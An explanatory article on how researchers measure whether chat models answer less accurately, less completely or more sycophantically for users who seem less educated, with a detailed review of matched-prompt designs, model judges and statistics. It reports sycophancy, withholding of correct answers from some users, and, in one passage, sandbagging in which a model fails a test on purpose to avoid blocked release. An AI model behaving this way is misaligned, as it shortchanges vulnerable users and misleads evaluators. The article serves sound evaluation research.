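# Whether language models answer differently depending on how expert or engaged the user seems, and how this is measured

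## What would it mean for a model to treat users differently by how capable they seem?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these programs further to reply to messages, producing chat models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People of every level of education ask them about homework, software, law and health. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether the answers depend on who seems to be asking. The concern is that someone who seems expert, educated or engaged may get a more accurate, complete or frank reply than someone who doesn't but asks the same thing. If so, the people who get worse answers would also be the least able to notice.

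Three people might ask a model what the same blood test result means. Their question is about a ferritin level of 12 micrograms per litre with normal haemoglobin, ferritin being a protein that stores iron. The first says they are a doctor. The second types in a hurry, without capitals or punctuation, and misspells "ferritin". The third gives their age, symptoms, diet and last year's result, mentions what they have already read, and asks whether low iron could explain their tiredness. The core of a good answer is the same for all three. Iron stores are low, anaemia has not developed, and somebody should find out why, because the cause could be anything from heavy periods to slow bleeding in the gut.

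The replies could still differ. The doctor might get technical terms, a list of further tests and no advice to consult a physician. The hurried writer might get four plain sentences, which could suit someone in a hurry or could leave out the bleeding. The careful writer might get a long reply that takes up every detail, or one that agrees too readily that iron explains the tiredness. Some of these differences help the reader while others give the reader a worse answer, and an outside observer may find it hard to tell which is which.

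### What the model receives

The model has access only to its input, which is mostly text, and not to the person using it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines that input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and the output of tools such as web search.

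Users typically see only part of the model's input. A company that builds an assistant for nurses could open every conversation with an instruction to assume clinical training, and the nurse would never read it. The input can also contain less than the user thinks. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, so a job the user mentioned an hour ago may no longer be included. OpenAI also notes that when a developer sends requests directly to the model, the model cannot determine whether there is any end user apart from the developer.

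Stored memory works through the same channel. *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* (Bryson, 2026) explains that nearly everything that looks like memory in a language model is text that the surrounding software saves, searches, summarises and sends again. Memory therefore lets signs of who a person is carry over from much older conversations. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a September comparison of consumer assistants, lists four ways a product can learn about someone: memories of earlier chats, a standing instruction that the user writes once, project folders with their own files, and connections to mail or a calendar. Claude keeps memories by default on every personal plan, including the free one. If someone tells an assistant in March that they left school at fifteen, the model may therefore receive that fact along with their question about ferritin in November, even if they don't mention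 it again.

### Stated, style and effort cues

A user cue is anything in the text that suggests who the user is. A stated cue is something the user says outright about themselves, such as their degree, job or age. Researchers often use stated cues because they are easy to write and vary. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) describe a common design in which the experimenter opens the prompt with "I am" and a short biography, such as that of a 38-year-old doctoral candidate, then checks whether the answer changes. The model cannot tell from the text alone whether such a statement is true.

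A style cue is a feature of how someone writes, such as spelling, grammar, vocabulary or sentence length. People give style cues without meaning to, and the cues can mislead, since a surgeon typing on a phone between operations may write worse than a schoolchild. Style can also make a user seem more expert. The message "ferritin 12, Hb normal, next step?" suggests a clinician, even though the writer hasn't claimed to be one.

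An effort cue is a sign of care or persistence, such as background the user supplies, a list of things already tried, or a follow-up that challenges the previous reply. Effort cues, more than the other kinds, can also contain information that improves the answer. The careful writer's symptoms and earlier result show effort, but they would let even a system that ignored effort give a better answer.

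OpenAI's current Model Spec, which replaced the 2025 version on 29 October 2026, makes a related distinction. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German trade site KIberblick, reports that models should keep what a user has said separate from what the model has inferred. Under this rule, a model would keep a degree the user mentions separate from a level of schooling it guessed from their spelling.

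### How an answer can be worse

Response quality means how good an answer is on a named measure. The measure must be named because an answer can do well on one and badly on another. The most obvious failure is a wrong answer, such as telling the hurried writer that a ferritin of 12 is normal. An incomplete answer contains nothing false but leaves out something the person needed, in this case the possibility of bleeding. A refusal gives no answer, or only advises the person to ask a professional.

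*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) marks each reply to a multiple-choice question as correct, incorrect or refused, and uses "withholding" for cases where a model answers a question correctly for some users but not for others. A model that refuses everyone may lack the knowledge or be following a rule. Withholding is harder to excuse because the correct reply to another user shows that the model could produce it.

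They also checked by hand for condescension, which an accuracy score would miss. A reply can explain the ferritin result perfectly and still talk down to the reader or mock their spelling. Mockery is a defect when a misspelling prompts it, but not when the user asks for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that generally overrides the default against abuse.

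A model may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to side with or please the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 paper, lists studies that measured sycophancy as agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a personal quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed a request for advice. Two papers that both report sycophancy may therefore have measured quite different behaviour. Batzner and colleagues add that the word implies the model aims to win approval, but the studies they reviewed never asked people how they perceived the replies. They would prefer a more modest term for such work, such as "agreeableness bias".

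Sandbagging ordinarily means deliberately performing below one's ability. In a 2022 experiment with user biographies, Ethan Perez and colleagues used the word for the possibility that a model gives worse answers than it could to users who seem less able to notice. *AI Deception* (2023) defines it as lower-quality output for users who appear less educated, a definition that does not require intent. The word has a separate meaning in research on AI safety testing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses it for a model that strategically understates its abilities, for instance by failing a mathematics test because a high score would prevent its release. That behaviour is aimed at evaluators and need not depend on how educated a user seems.

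These failings differ from tailoring, which changes the level, length or vocabulary of an answer to suit the person without making it less true or less useful to them. A model that writes "another iron test" for the hurried writer and "transferrin saturation" for the physician has tailored its answer, but if it mentions possible bleeding only to the physician, it has given the hurried writer a worse answer. Completeness alone is a poor guide to which answer is better, though. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the spec in 2024, includes a developer's instruction to tutor a ninth-grade algebra student and offer hints instead of the solution. The hints supply fewer facts, but they may well be the better answer for someone who is trying to learn algebra.

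Researchers disagree about where personalisation ends and sycophancy begins. Batzner and colleagues warn that prompts with a user biography may conflate the two. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (fitting in with the user) and epistemic integrity (keeping to what is true and well supported). On this view, adapting to the user is acceptable until it makes the reply less truthful. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) instead treats personalisation as a dimension of every type of sycophancy, so a sycophantic reply can be more or less personal. The boundary view is more useful here because it directs attention to what the user lost. OpenAI takes a similar view in its stated standard for personalisation, which, according to KIberblick, is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received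 a better answer without it.

### Where a difference could come from

Suppose the hurried writer does get the thinner answer. Before taking that seriously, researchers would want to see it happen with matched prompts, which are versions of one request that differ only in a cue about the user. They would then want to know the cause. Developers make a chat model in stages, any of which could cause the difference.

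The model may just be continuing text in the register it was given. In its training data, questions written in textbook prose tend to appear near textbook answers, and questions full of typos tend to appear near casual ones. *AI Deception* offers this explanation for poorer answers to poorly written prompts. The model would only have to imitate how such exchanges usually go, without estimating the user's ability. Later training on conversations could weaken this habit, but experiments would have to measure how much of it remains.

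Preference training may reward answers that raters like even when those answers are wrong. In the usual form, the model produces several answers to a prompt, human or automated raters mark the ones they prefer, and a second program learns to predict those marks. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn higher predicted marks. With human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can favour true answers only as far as they can tell which answers are true. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with little expertise in a topic are likely to favour answers that confirm what they already believe. This would hurt some users more than others only if the model also learned which prompts go with which raters. That could happen where raters write their own prompts, since prompts that show limited knowledge would then tend to have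 their answers scored by raters with limited knowledge.

Feedback from ordinary users can also encourage sycophancy. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in explaining the problem, mentioned changes meant to take better account of user feedback, including an additional reward signal. Preference training could also make models too cautious. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that it may discourage a model from answering people whom the answer might confuse or mislead, even when the model has the answer.

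Developers may also have asked for the difference, as they did directly with the algebra tutor. The 2025 Spec contained defaults, called guidelines, that contextual cues or a user's history could override without an explicit request. The revised Spec, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, leaves style largely to people's preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user may ask for a particular slant, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the person wants to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite errors, chasing the user's immediate approval and privately deciding what the user "really" wants. A model that shortens an answer because the user seems unlikely to follow it risks the second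 error. These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them.

People sometimes call the whole pattern "merit-based", a hypothesis that the model gives its best answers to users who show ability or effort. A difference in answers alone does not establish this. The doctor's fuller answer might come from a developer's rule that allows clinical detail for anyone who claims a medical job, and the careful writer's might come from the extra facts in the question. Preference training could even give users who seem capable worse answers, if it taught a model to defer to a confident expert who is mistaken. Learning that the hurried writer who got the thin answer was a haematologist on a night shift would not settle the cause either. The misspellings might have lowered some internal estimate of the writer's ability, or they might have set the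 register of the reply without any such estimate.

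## How is a difference in response quality measured with matched prompts?

The experimenter starts with a set of questions and turns each into matched prompts, plus a control prompt that has no user cue. The model answers every version, preferably several times. Each answer gets a score on a named measure, and the experimenter subtracts one version's score from the other's, question by question. The mean of those differences is the quality gap:

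quality gap = (1/n) × Σ [ Q(answer | question, cue A) − Q(answer | question, cue B) ]

Q is the score, the vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all n questions. In an invented example, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right when the prompt mentions a medical degree (user A) and 870 right when it mentions leaving school at fifteen (user B). The quality gap is 0.03, or three percentage points in A's favour. The control prompt, which has no cue, helps show which cue changed the model's accuracy. If the model also gets 900 right with the control prompt, mentioning leaving school early lowered its accuracy, but if it gets 870 right, mentioning the degree raised it.

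### Choosing the questions

A difference between two answers counts as a defect only if both users should have received the same answer. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's apparent race or gender changes advice on health, pay and law. Its salary questions state the job, city, degree and years of experience, so there is no legitimate reason for the answer to vary with race or gender. Education is harder to test this way, because a doctor may have good reason to want a different explanation of a ferritin result than a layperson does. Researchers often avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the right option is the same for everyone.

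The questions also need checking. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found punctuation faults in 10.9% of the items in CommonsenseQA, a widely used set of reasoning questions, and picked 150 faultless tasks by hand from each of five such sets. Faulty punctuation matters particularly here because it can act as a style cue in every version of the prompt. Real people's questions may also contain stated cues. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, used posts from a Reddit forum and first had to remove abbreviations such as "23F", which give the writer's age and gender.

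### Inserting the cue

The simplest method is to put a short biography before the question, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. The experimenter controls every word and can reuse the same text with a thousand questions. But few people describe themselves and their hobbies before asking how the water cycle works. A biography also tends to convey traits other than the one under study, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be caricatures that exaggerate the results.

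A closing phrase is shorter and easier to isolate. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, added sentences such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer" to questions about work. Researchers can change one attribute by changing one word, and people do sometimes write this way. But the cue always has the same form and always comes just before the model's answer, where it may have more influence than in the middle of a longer message. Fuentes and Mueller list their reliance on a few fixed templates as a limitation.

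Rewriting the question in another style is closer to ordinary use, since every message has a style. Tonneau and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 nano, to translate their questions from Standard American English into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. This method gives researchers less control over the question, because a rewrite can shift the emphasis or drop a detail, so that the two users ask slightly different things.

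The cue can also come from an earlier conversation, which the experimenter places before the test question. Weeber and colleagues consider this the most realistic method, because any message after the first one in a chat has such a history. But it also isolates the cue least well. For example, one conversation Tonneau and colleagues used is about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, so it reveals the user's interests as well as their way of writing. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) notes that the method also differs from real use, because the topic may change abruptly between the old chat and the test question, and the test question has the same wording for every user.

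Some experiments imitate assistants that store facts about their users. In *ConMem* (2026), the two prompts differ only in a block of optional information about the user, which the model is told to use where relevant. This is as controlled as adding a user biography to the prompt, and it resembles what a product with memory sends to the model.

The way a prompt signals the user's identity can change the measured result. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts through three models, including GPT-5.2, and measured how far each identity cue shifted the answers from those to the control prompt. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when race was signalled in the same way for both, but the correlation fell to 0.66 when the same race was signalled in different ways. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the identity it conveyed. In legal advice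 from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

Weeber and colleagues compared six kinds of cue on seven models, mostly open models from 2024 and 2025. Highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than implicit ones. Neither team varied education, but the results are a reason to doubt any claim about "less educated users" that rests on a single way of signalling education. An explicit biography probably produces an effect near the upper end of the range. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) recommends prioritizing signals that would realistically appear in a user's chat history.

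### One design in detail

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) compared the answers a model gives when only the user's identity changes, which researchers call a counterfactual design. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and paired each with eight identities, one for every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. A typical prompt began "I am a younger male immigrant professional" and then stated the request. They sent the prompts to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, both old models by then, between 20 December 2025 and 5 January 2026.

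Every prompt also required an answer of about 120 to 150 words containing recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan. This fixed format made the answers easy to compare, and average length hardly varied between identities. But it also prevented a model from giving one person three paragraphs and another person one, even if it would normally do so. The design can therefore detect differences in tone much better than differences in completeness, which users might also care about.

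Neither model refused any request. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues counted several kinds of words, including a list of 18 "hedges" such as "might" and "perhaps", and computed a sentiment score. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men (0.73 hedges per 100 words) than with older US-born women (0.40). By the paper's definition, the difference is about half a hedging word in a 150-word answer. The study had no control prompt, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 was unusually cautious with the younger men or unusually direct with the older women.

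### What simple scores miss

Multiple-choice accuracy is the easiest score to defend because the answer key is fixed and no one has to judge the prose. However, it doesn't measure explanation or tone. It also loses sensitivity when questions are too easy, because accuracy can barely differ between users if a model gets 99% right for everybody.

The refusal rate measures a failure that users notice at once. Researchers can count refusals by searching for typical phrases, as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did, but this may mistake a disclaimer for a refusal or miss a polite evasion. A low refusal rate is also weak evidence of equal treatment, since a model can answer everyone and still answer some people badly. Discarding replies that don't fit the required format can also bias the comparison. Weeber and colleagues excluded about 1% of replies to closed questions as invalid. This is harmless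 if the failures are random, but it would hide part of the gap if a model mostly failed to choose an option for one kind of user.

A chat model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may answer a question correctly for user A and wrongly for user B by chance, without withholding the answer from B. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right, whoever asks. With one answer per user, it will get about 9% of questions (0.9 × 0.1) right for A and wrong for B, and another 9% the other way round. To establish withholding on a particular question, the experimenter has to ask it repeatedly for both users.

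Reading level estimates how much schooling a text demands. The usual measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A reply to the ferritin question might read: "Your iron stores are low. You do not have anaemia yet. Ask your doctor to find out why." It has 18 words, 3 sentences and 23 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.28 − 15.59, or about 1.8. A version for a clinician might read: "Iron stores are depleted without anaemia, so the underlying cause needs investigation." That is one sentence of 12 words and 26 syllables, with a grade of about 14.7. The grades differ by about thirteen years of schooling, although the two replies say nearly the same thing. Changing "low" to "fine" in the first reply makes it wrong but leaves its grade at 1.8.

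Fuentes and Mueller averaged this grade with the Dale–Chall score, which also counts words outside a list familiar to children of about ten. The average captures vocabulary better but has the same basic fault. It can show that a model changed its language for someone, but a separate score is needed to show whether the person lost anything. Word counts such as the hedging rate have a similar weakness, because a hedge can belong in a good answer. For example, a careful doctor would write "This could be caused by bleeding."

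### Model judges

Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, and paying experts to read thousands of them is expensive. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers against a rubric. A judge can assess completeness, relevance and tone, which a multiple-choice answer key can't. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 such judgments of medical answers for *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

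Scores that models give to answers need careful interpretation because they may partly reflect length. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, even after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote the answer and its position in the list. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage because they can contain more useful information. The researchers could not say how much because they had not finished their blinded review by physicians.

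Other work separates length from quality more clearly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, examined pairs that human annotators had rated as ties. When the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. A preference for length is therefore common but varies by judge, and judges that have it still show some ability to recognise real content.

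Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred content with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) to the same content in plain prose. On a subset of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that rate research ideas. Presentation style affected clarity scores most, but it also affected feasibility scores, which it should not change.

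These faults matter a great deal for matched prompts because a user cue can change the length and layout of an answer. If the doctor gets 400 words under headings and the hurried writer gets four plain sentences, a judge that scores long answers with headings more highly will report a quality gap even if both answers contain everything that matters. Judges also favour answers from their own model. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. This bias should matter less here because one model writes both answers in a matched pair, so the advantage largely cancels out.

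The best evidence in favour of model judges comes from Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin had inexpensive models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. With a full rubric, differences between judges accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but when Lin compared the models that wrote the answers, there was no sign that judges rewarded length itself. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, a measure of agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 is perfect agreement), and scores rose.

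Lin used only 24 examination questions and had no human graders for comparison, but the practical lesson, that the judge should be told what a correct answer must contain, is still plausible. For the ferritin question, the list would include low iron stores, no anaemia, a need to find the cause and possible bleeding. A judge checking for those four points is less likely to reward an answer for its headings. Career advice is harder to grade this way because questions like "How should I ask for a promotion?" have no official answer.

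Experimenters can also withhold information from the judge. The ConMem judge receives neither the stored fact about the user nor any indication of which of two answers drew on it. Without that precaution, the judge might apply a lower standard to answers for a user with little schooling. But a judge with no information about the reader cannot distinguish good tailoring from a poor answer. *The Severance Problem* (2026) gives the judge the user's profile but not the prompting condition that produced the answer, and compares the judge's scores with the choices of two human raters. Even careful blinding can fail if the answer reveals the cue, for instance by opening with "As a physician, you will know".

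In *NoeVera* (2026), a study of an AI research system, two judges from different model families score each answer without knowing which system wrote it, a third grader settles large disagreements, and two human researchers grade a sample. The study also adjusts the scores statistically to a common answer length. With matched prompts, if the answer to the hurried writer is shorter because it leaves out the bleeding, this adjustment removes from the measured gap part of the harm that the experiment is meant to detect. A study can therefore report the gap both with and without the adjustment.

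The effect of answer order is easier to control for. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges favoured whichever answer came first, on every criterion and in every language, whereas Soumik found almost no such effect in five judges. An experimenter can ask the judge to compare the answers twice, reversing their order the second time, and count a tie when the verdicts conflict.

### Comparing within each question

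Once every answer has a score, the remaining problem is chance. The invented example from the beginning can be broken down by question:

| | Right for B | Wrong for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right for A** | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| **Wrong for A** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

An unpaired test uses only the totals, 900 and 870, as if A and B had each answered a separate set of questions. The gap of three percentage points is about 2.1 times its standard error (z ≈ 2.1). If the cue had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04), which is just under the 0.05 threshold many journals use.

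McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the two measurements disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs on which they agree carry no information about a difference. Here, the disagreements are the 50 questions answered correctly only for A and the 20 answered correctly only for B. If the cue had no effect, these 70 should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, (50 − 20)² ÷ 70, or about 12.9, which gives p < 0.001. A common correction for small counts lowers the statistic to 12.0, and p remains below 0.001.

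Pairing leaves the quality gap at three points but narrows its 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.8 points down to 1.4 to 4.6 points. The interval narrows because pairing removes the variation in difficulty between questions, which affects both users alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends pairing wherever two sets of scores come from the same questions. Pairing also works for graded scores, such as a judge's marks, by using the difference between the two scores on each question.

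### Sampling more than once

Some of those 70 disagreements would disappear if the experimenter ran the same prompts again, and new ones would appear. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, scoring two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and scoring four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

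Combining pairing with averaging makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to reach p < 0.05. Pairing alone reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. The benefit could be larger with matched prompts, because one model's answers to two versions of a prompt should agree more often than answers from different models.

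Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, can hide or exaggerate a difference in quality. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues set it to 0.2 and took one answer per prompt, while Vaugrante and colleagues set it to 0. Miller advises against lowering it unless the low setting is itself of interest. At zero, a model choosing between two options always gives the more probable one. If a cue cuts the probability of a right answer from 90% to 60%, the model still answers correctly both times and the difference disappears. If another cue cuts it from 55% to 45%, the answer changes from right to wrong, so a drop of 10 percentage points looks like a drop from 100% to 0%.

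Using several versions of each cue matters as much as sampling several answers. If a study compares one biography of a surgeon who plays the violin with one of a mechanic who fishes, a thousand questions can reliably show that the model treats those two texts differently, but not that education is the reason. Attributing the difference to education is safer when each group has several biographies, with hobbies and places varied independently of schooling. Weeber and colleagues used five names, templates or conversations for each persona and sampled three answers to each prompt.

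The statistics should also account for the fact that answers to prompts with the same biography are related. Miller shows how to adjust for such clusters and reports that ignoring them can make the error look three times smaller than it is. Miller's example concerns questions about a shared passage of text, but the same reasoning applies to a shared biography. A study with two biographies per group provides very little evidence about the group, however many questions it includes.

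### Many comparisons and null results

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight identities on four language scores, making 112 comparisons per model, and presented the pairs with the largest effects. Even if identity made no difference, we would expect five or six of the 112 tests to fall below p = 0.05. The lowest p-value they report is 0.012, for hedging. This would not pass the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and gives a threshold of 0.0018 even if only the 28 hedging comparisons are counted. They report uncorrected values and appropriately describe the findings as exploratory.

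The Holm–Bonferroni method is a little less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, tests the next smallest against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Soumik applied it to 20 comparisons of ways to correct judges' biases. A result with p = 0.004 failed because the threshold at that step was about 0.003. Researchers searching many topics or models for leads may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those they report. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses it to compare many pairs of models.

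Failing to find a difference raises the opposite problem. A study can miss a real gap simply because it asked too few questions, so a null result means little without the smallest gap that the study could reliably have detected. By convention, "reliably" means an 80% chance of detection, a level that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as often taken to be the minimum. For paired right-or-wrong scores with one answer per prompt, Miller's formula comes down to roughly

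smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(d ÷ n)

where n is the number of questions and d is the share on which the two versions disagree. In the invented example d is 0.07, so 1,000 questions can reliably reveal a gap of about 2.3 points. Detecting a one-point gap would take around 5,500 questions. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, with 30 prompts, say that their study could detect medium-sized effects but had limited power for smaller ones.

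Vaugrante and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference in accuracy between users described as educated and uneducated. In June 2024 they placed biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before 750 reasoning tasks and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Average accuracy was 0.1 points higher for the uneducated users. They used chi-square tests, apparently on total scores without pairing the answers to each task. For one model that gets 80% of the tasks right, such a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.8 points or more. Pooling six models makes the test more sensitive to a gap they all share, but a gap in just one of them would shrink to a sixth of its size in the average. The result is good evidence against a large general effect on tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence against a two- or three-point drop in accuracy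 for less educated users in any single model.

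## Do models give less accurate answers to users who say they have little education?

Vaugrante and colleagues were trying to repeat a 2022 experiment that later work about stated education builds on. In that experiment, reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues placed short first-person biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" people before factual questions and compared the accuracy of the answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later adapted one of these biographies. Their educated user is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate who plays the violin and goes rock climbing.

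The questions came from a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in *TruthfulQA* (2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, and many of the questions concern popular misconceptions. One asks what colour Greek and Roman statues were when they were new. Sculptors painted them, though many people would say they were white. When the test appeared, the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully.

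According to *AI Deception*, Perez and colleagues found that accuracy dropped for the uneducated users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the experiment used a single set of questions and models unavailable to the public, and that it reported no score for the same questions without a biography. Vaugrante and colleagues add that the paper omits details needed to repeat the experiment.

The missing no-biography baseline matters most, because a biography may lower accuracy whoever it describes. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) tested two models on 514 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with and without profiles of ten simulated users. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored lower with every profile than in any run without one. The study did not vary education, so the loss came from adding information about a user at all.

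### Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study

Poole-Dayan and colleagues included a control prompt. They posted their study in June 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2026, when the three models they tested were about two years old: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B. The models answered multiple-choice questions, the 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The researchers gave the models a standing instruction to reply with one of the answer choices and nothing else. They ran every experiment four times.

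The four users in the main experiment were the neuroscientist, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a Russian villager who fishes and repairs old cars. On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for Jimmy and Alexei than with no biography. On SciQ, only Claude clearly did worse for them (p < 0.01). Llama's accuracy fell significantly only for Alexei, and only at the looser threshold of p < 0.1, while GPT-4's small losses were not significant. MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account of the work, overstates these results, reporting significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

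Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much besides schooling, including grammar, hobbies and profession. The researchers therefore wrote two further pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian, in which the hobbies and other details were identical, the language was very similar and only the education changed. These pairs are the closest thing in the study to matched prompts that isolate education. The percentages of correct answers were:

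| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
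| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 was about equally accurate for all four users, and none of its scores differed significantly from the control. Claude's accuracy, however, depended on the user's education. The gap between the more and less educated users was about 2.4 percentage points on each test for the Americans, but 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ for the Iranians. Claude gave the less educated Iranian a wrong answer, or none, to nearly a third of the SciQ science questions.

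Llama's results fit the hypothesis poorly. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least 11 points, including those of the highly educated users, and it was more accurate for the less educated American than for the educated one. On TruthfulQA it scored highest with the less educated Iranian, six points above the control.

A separate experiment on country of origin gives more biographies to compare. For the highly educated users, the researchers adapted real self-descriptions of doctoral students and set them in the United States, Iran and China, with a male and a female name for each. They then had GPT-4 help write six less educated counterparts. Averaging the six scores in each group gives:

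| Model and test | No biography | Six highly educated users | Six less educated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 78.4 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.2 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 89.9 | 75.0 |

Here GPT-4 did score slightly lower on science questions, by two or three points relative to the control, for every less educated user. Claude again did worse for the less educated group on both tests. But on TruthfulQA, Claude scored higher for the Chinese man and woman with doctoral biographies (82.2% and 81.0%) than for the control (78.2%). Llama gave more truthful answers to the less educated group than to the doctoral students.

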